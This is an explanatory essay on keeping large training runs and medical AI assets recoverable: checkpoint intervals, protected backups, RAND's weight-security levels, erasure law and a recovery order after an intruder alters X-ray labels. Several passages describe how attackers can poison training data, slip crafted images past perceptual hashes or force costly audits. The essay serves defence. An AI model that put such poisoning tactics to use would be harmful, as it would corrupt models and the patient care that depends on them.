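Large training runs often stop even without an attacker. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta was training its 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 processors. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. The processors worked in step, so a single failure could force the whole job to restart. Another 47 interruptions were planned, and these were mostly less worrying because staff can save a checkpoint before a planned stop.

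Over the 54 days, an unexpected interruption occurred on average about every 3.1 hours. After each one, the run returns to its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but training may have to pause while the program writes them.

Let T be the time between checkpoints, W the time it takes to write one, and M the mean time between failures. Writing takes up a share W/T of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and wastes T/2, so repeated work takes up a share T/(2M). The total is

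W/T + T/(2M),

which is lowest when the two parts are equal. That gives

T = √(2 × W × M),

known as the Young–Daly rule. If a checkpoint takes 2 minutes to write and failures come every 186 minutes, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 186), or about 27 minutes.

| Processors | Mean time between failures | Pause for each checkpoint | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes | 27 minutes | 15% |
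| 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4% |
| 1,000 | 49 hours | 2 minutes | 109 minutes | 4% |

The last row assumes that each processor fails as often as Meta's did, so a cluster one-sixteenth the size fails one-sixteenth as often. Newer processors may be more or less reliable than the ones Meta used for a model it released in 2024.

The two-minute pause is only an illustration, and Meta's pauses must have been shorter. Meta reports that over 90% of the elapsed time went on useful training, but two-minute pauses would have wasted 15% even with perfect timing. By the same formula, losing less than 10% requires pauses of under a minute. Meta says it reduced the time for checkpoints and restarts. One way to shorten the checkpoint pause is to copy the checkpoint quickly into spare memory and resume training while another program writes it to disk.

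### A separate schedule for attacks

The Young–Daly rule assumes that failures happen at random and leave earlier checkpoints readable, but an attacker with the right password can delete every checkpoint at once. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 processors would take about 17 days. A developer who saved a checkpoint every 109 minutes could lose at most 109 minutes' work to a broken processor, but an intruder could destroy all 17 days' work, even if the developer saved twice as often to the same folder.

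The developer therefore needs a second schedule for copies under separate credentials. The rule cannot set that schedule, because nobody knows the mean time between attacks. The developer has to base it on a recovery point objective instead. The processors cost $72,000 a day, so the choice looks like this:

| Recovery point objective | Protected copies in 17 days | Monthly price of keeping them all | Most computing lost |
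|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 17 | $380 | $72,000 |
| 6 hours | 68 | $1,530 | $18,000 |
| 1 hour | 408 | $9,200 | $3,000 |

An attack would come, on average, halfway between two copies, so copying every six hours instead of daily would save about $27,000 if an attack happened. The extra storage would cost $1,150. On these figures, the extra copies are worth making if the chance of such an attack during the run is above about 4%.

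The developer can make the six-hourly schedule cheaper by locking one copy a day for 90 days, in case somebody discovers corruption late, and the other three for only three days. At most 26 copies would then exist at once, for about $590 a month. That is roughly $200 more than daily copies alone, so an attack probability of only about 0.8% would justify the extra expense. The lock periods need thought before the run starts, because nobody can shorten them afterwards.

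Copying 980 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, and the copy offers no protection until it is complete. To lose no more than six hours' work, the developer therefore has to start a new copy slightly more often than every six hours. It should also load at least one of the protected copies each day to check that the files are readable, because an intruder who cannot delete a locked copy might encrypt the checkpoints before the backup system collects them.

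## Where do integrity, availability and secrecy controls conflict?

Keeping protected copies of a model or dataset makes it harder to destroy, but each copy gives thieves another target and may preserve poisoned files or personal data that the owner ought to delete. Checks against corruption can also reduce availability, because a failed check can stop work as effectively as an attack.

### Checks that stop work

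The NSA and its partners advise aborting training and auditing the database after a failed certificate check. This is sensible, because one unauthorised change may mean there are others, but it also lets someone delay a project by altering a single record. At the earlier price of $72,000 a day for 1,000 processors, a three-day audit would waste $216,000 of computing time. The attacker could then alter another record to force another audit.

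Pausing the run loses less work than abandoning it, because the developer can save a checkpoint first and resume from it if the audit clears the data the model has already trained on.

Another option is to quarantine the records that fail and train on the rest. The developer must then know which records changed, which a hash tree can reveal but a single signature on the whole database cannot. Software builds the tree by hashing every record, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until a single hash remains, which the developer signs. Changing a record changes every hash above it, so the developer can find the altered record by comparing the tree with a trusted copy from the top down and following the mismatch. In an archive of 100,000 X-rays, that takes about 17 steps.

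If the hospital quarantines X-rays that fail the check and trains without them, an attacker can remove X-rays from training by damaging them. Tampering with most of the portable X-rays of collapsed lungs would bias the next model just as deleting them would, yet less than 1% of the archive would fail the check. The hospital should therefore replace failed records from a backup. It should also set limits on failures, both overall and within each important group of patients, and stop the run if any limit is exceeded.

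### Good data that fails a hash check

Strict checks on web data can reject a lot of harmless material. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned web images, and downloaded the images again in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Anyone who followed the agencies' advice and discarded every mismatch would lose the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online.

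Most of the changes were probably benign. Websites resize and re-encode images, and either change produces a different hash. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both their owners and their images. Comparing exact hashes flagged two domains that comparing the images by appearance had not, but both were false alarms. The owners were the same as before, but their domain records had lapsed and the sites had re-encoded the images.

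A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the data. However, an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes this check, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider it a meaningful defence. The agencies say dataset publishers can flag changed files for review. At five seconds per image, reviewing 1.8 million images would take 2,500 hours, and reviewers could still miss subtle poison.

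A developer who had kept a backup of the 2018 files could apply the strict check without losing any data. Publishers cannot easily offer everyone such a copy, because hosting the images would cost money and raise privacy and legal problems.

Other checks only delay the data. Carlini and colleagues estimate that giving Wikipedia's editors a day to review a snapshot, instead of five minutes, would raise the share of malicious edits they reverse from 50% to 90%. Few developers would mind using a snapshot that is a day older.

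### Spare copies and theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels for developers of the most advanced models. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report covers only theft, not integrity or availability, although RAND acknowledges that both are important.

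Each level includes the requirements of those below it. From SL2 upwards, they increasingly affect backups:

| Level | RAND's advice | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Protect every copy to the same standard, and block or search for copies that fall short | A backup needs as much protection as the original |
| SL3 | Keep weights in a few central locations, let at most 20 people make copies, and require several people to approve each full copy | Staff cannot improvise a backup during an emergency |
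| SL4 | Keep weights in physically separate setups and limit how much data can leave them | Several copies are allowed, but moving one is difficult |
| SL5 | Isolate the weights completely, except in specialised hardware, and provide no way to retrieve a lost key | Losing the key means losing that copy |

SL3 also bars outside services from access to the weights, which would rule out a commercial backup service that could read them.

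At SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected setup through continuous connections to, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year. At that rate, sending one copy of the weights to another site would take 20 years. A checkpoint that can resume training is about seven times larger and would take 140 years, so off-site backups would presumably have to travel on approved physical drives. The limit would not affect copies made inside the protected setup, which can be a whole data centre, but a fire there could destroy them all.

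RAND also recommends encrypting weights with a key that exists only in a protected part of the processor, and processing them there. If that hardware fails, nobody can read that copy of the weights. The developer therefore needs a second setup with a copy that can be read independently of the first.

Security reviews can delay repairs as well. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so an organisation that wants to restore its model within an hour should have its recovery code approved in advance. At SL5, staff may not break the security rules even to repair a system that is down.

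The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how strictly to limit access to model weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

RAND's later work keeps the emphasis on secrecy. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that developers can now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design protects confidentiality and integrity by limiting connectivity and restricting physical access, both of which would probably slow a recovery. Another RAND report extends the security levels to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. These are harder to protect from theft than weights because they are spread across an organisation. This also helps recovery, because an attacker would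 struggle to destroy knowledge that many employees share.

Most organisations face a milder version of this conflict. RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model that anyone can download. A hospital's adapted model needs more protection, partly because an attacker might extract patient information from it. But few hospitals need defences designed to stop the most capable spy agencies.

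Encryption makes extra copies safer, because a thief cannot use one without the key. The developer can then store several copies of the weights and concentrate on protecting a key of perhaps 32 bytes. But the same conflict applies to the key. Suppose that each stored key or share has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, all independently:

| How the developer stores the key | Chance of losing it | Chance that a thief gets it |
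|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 0.01% | 14% |
| Five shares, all needed | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last arrangement is the best compromise, provided the risks are independent. If all five shares were kept in one building, a single fire could destroy them. The arrangement may also be unacceptable at SL5, where RAND rules out any system for retrieving keys. Even with a well-protected key, the developer has to decrypt a backup to test it, so the test machine needs as much protection as the one that normally runs the model.

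### Locked copies and the duty to delete

Under British and EU law, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, though it can sometimes refuse. *Right to erasure*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, gives the example of a healthcare provider that keeps a former patient's records in case of legal claims. That reason might not cover a second copy of an X-ray that the provider keeps only to train a model. If the provider has to erase that copy, the request also applies to backups, but nobody can delete anything from an immutable backup until its lock expires.

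Regulators differ on how long data due for deletion can stay in backups. The ICO lets an organisation keep the data until they are overwritten on an established schedule, as long as it puts them "beyond use" until then and tells the person clearly what will happen. *UK ICO issues guidance on deleting personal data* (2012), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the ICO's original conditions for putting data beyond use. These include giving no other organisation access to the data and deleting them permanently once possible. A 90-day lock on backups fits these conditions much better than a ten-year one.

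The Polish regulator is stricter. It stated in November 2025 that organisations must also delete the data from backups and choose backup systems that make this possible, according to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has not settled the question. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on responses from 764 organisations and lists deletion from backups among seven recurring problems. Many organisations excluded backups by default without justifying it. The EDPB says it and the national regulators may consider further guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. It also criticises organisations that use ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion, so removing a patient's name from an X-ray may not be enough.

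British guidance could change too. The ICO's *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, which covers law enforcement, is under review because of a data law passed in June 2025.

The hospital can erase data from a locked backup by destroying encryption keys. It encrypts each patient's X-rays with a separate key before backing them up. To erase one patient's images, it destroys that patient's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable without changing the backup. The NSA and its partners recommend a similar method, cryptographic erase, for drives that an organisation is about to reuse or discard.

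The keys then need backups that the hospital can delete. Keys for 50,000 patients would take up only 1.6 megabytes, so the hospital could easily copy them often. If it keeps each copy for 30 days, a destroyed key is gone from every backup after that time. A shorter period would complete the erasure sooner but leave less time to undo a malicious deletion. Destroying a key doesn't affect unencrypted copies of the X-rays on a researcher's laptop, or a model that has already trained on them.

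Personal data are not the only files that an owner may need to remove:

| What the backup contains | Can it wait until the lock expires? | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data that someone has asked to erase | Sometimes, depending on the regulator | Destroy the key, or put the data beyond use and keep the lock short |
| Material that is illegal to possess | Often not | Screen new data before locking them, and get legal advice if something is found later |
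| Poisoned training data | Usually, if nobody can train on them | Block them from being restored, and keep one sealed copy for investigators |

The NSA and its partners advise organisations not to store suspicious data. That is good advice for newly arrived data, but after an attack, the poisoned files may be the best evidence of what the trigger is. Some unlearning methods also need examples of the poison. The agencies briefly acknowledge the wider conflict between keeping and deleting data when they recommend append-only databases, noting that an organisation may need to delete material that is no longer relevant.

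Restoring an old backup could reverse a deletion, whatever the reason for it. *GDPR and backups*, a guide from the backup company ProBackup, recommends keeping a list of erased records, called a deletion index, so that the organisation can delete them again after a restore. The hospital could add the hashes of poisoned files to the same list. It should store the list separately from the backups, because restoring last month's system would otherwise replace the current list with last month's. The list should identify patients by random numbers instead of names, so that it doesn't become another collection of personal data.

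### Restoring data without restoring the poison

The fastest way to recover is to load the newest backup, but that backup is also the most likely to contain recently poisoned data. Finding an older, clean copy usually depends on provenance records and change logs, which the attacker may have deleted.

When Carlini and colleagues searched LAION-400M for signs of poisoning, they could not compare the images byte for byte because the original files had not been kept. They could only compare numerical summaries of the images for similarity.

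The signed, append-only ledger that the NSA and its partners recommend makes tampering easier to detect. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the one before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n + hash of entry n − 1),

where H is the hash function. Changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the link to the next one. But cutting off the last 200 entries leaves a shorter ledger in which every link is still valid. The hospital therefore needs to store the latest hash somewhere else, along with a copy of the ledger. For developers at SL4, RAND recommends sending logs over one-way connections to a separate network, where an intruder on the main network cannot edit them.

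If the logs are gone, the backups can partly replace them. Suppose the hospital has 90 nightly copies and can recognise an altered label. It can find the first bad copy by checking the middle copy, then repeatedly checking the middle of whichever half must contain the first bad one. This takes at most seven checks, provided the altered labels stayed in every later copy. If nobody can recognise the altered labels, the search does not work, and the hospital has to choose between an older copy that is more likely to be clean and a newer one that preserves more work.

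Checking also takes time that the recovery plan may not allow. A hash comparison takes less than three minutes even for a 140-gigabyte model hashed at one gigabyte per second, but the hospital still has to find out whether it trained that model before the poisoning began.

### A recovery order for corruption and destruction

Suppose an intruder alters labels for 45 days and then deletes the archive to hide the changes. If the hospital treats this only as a deletion, it will restore last night's copy, with the altered labels still in it. A safer order would be:

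1. Isolate the affected systems. The hospital blocks the intruder's access, changes passwords and switches to its manual procedure. It preserves the logs and stops old backups from expiring, since the only clean copy might otherwise reach its deletion date during the investigation.

2. Find the clean restore point. Staff use the separately stored ledger to date the first unauthorised change, then choose the newest copy from before it. They do this for each asset, because the labels, the weights and the retrieval index may have different clean dates.

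3. Verify the chosen copies on a machine that is disconnected from the main network. Staff check hashes and signatures against records that the intruder could not reach, and radiologists review a sample of the labels. If the ledger is incomplete, they should review a larger sample and consider an older copy.

4. Restore the keys first, then the approved weights and the data, onto clean systems with new passwords. Software applies the deletion index before anyone can use the restored data. Radiologists check the labels from the last 45 days before adding them back, so the hospital does not have to throw away all the genuine work from that period.

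5. Retest the model before reconnecting it. Staff run the fixed X-rays, check the results for each important group of patients and try any trigger that the investigation has found. They withdraw every model trained on the altered labels and retrain where necessary. The hospital lets its old backups expire again only after the restored system has passed these tests.
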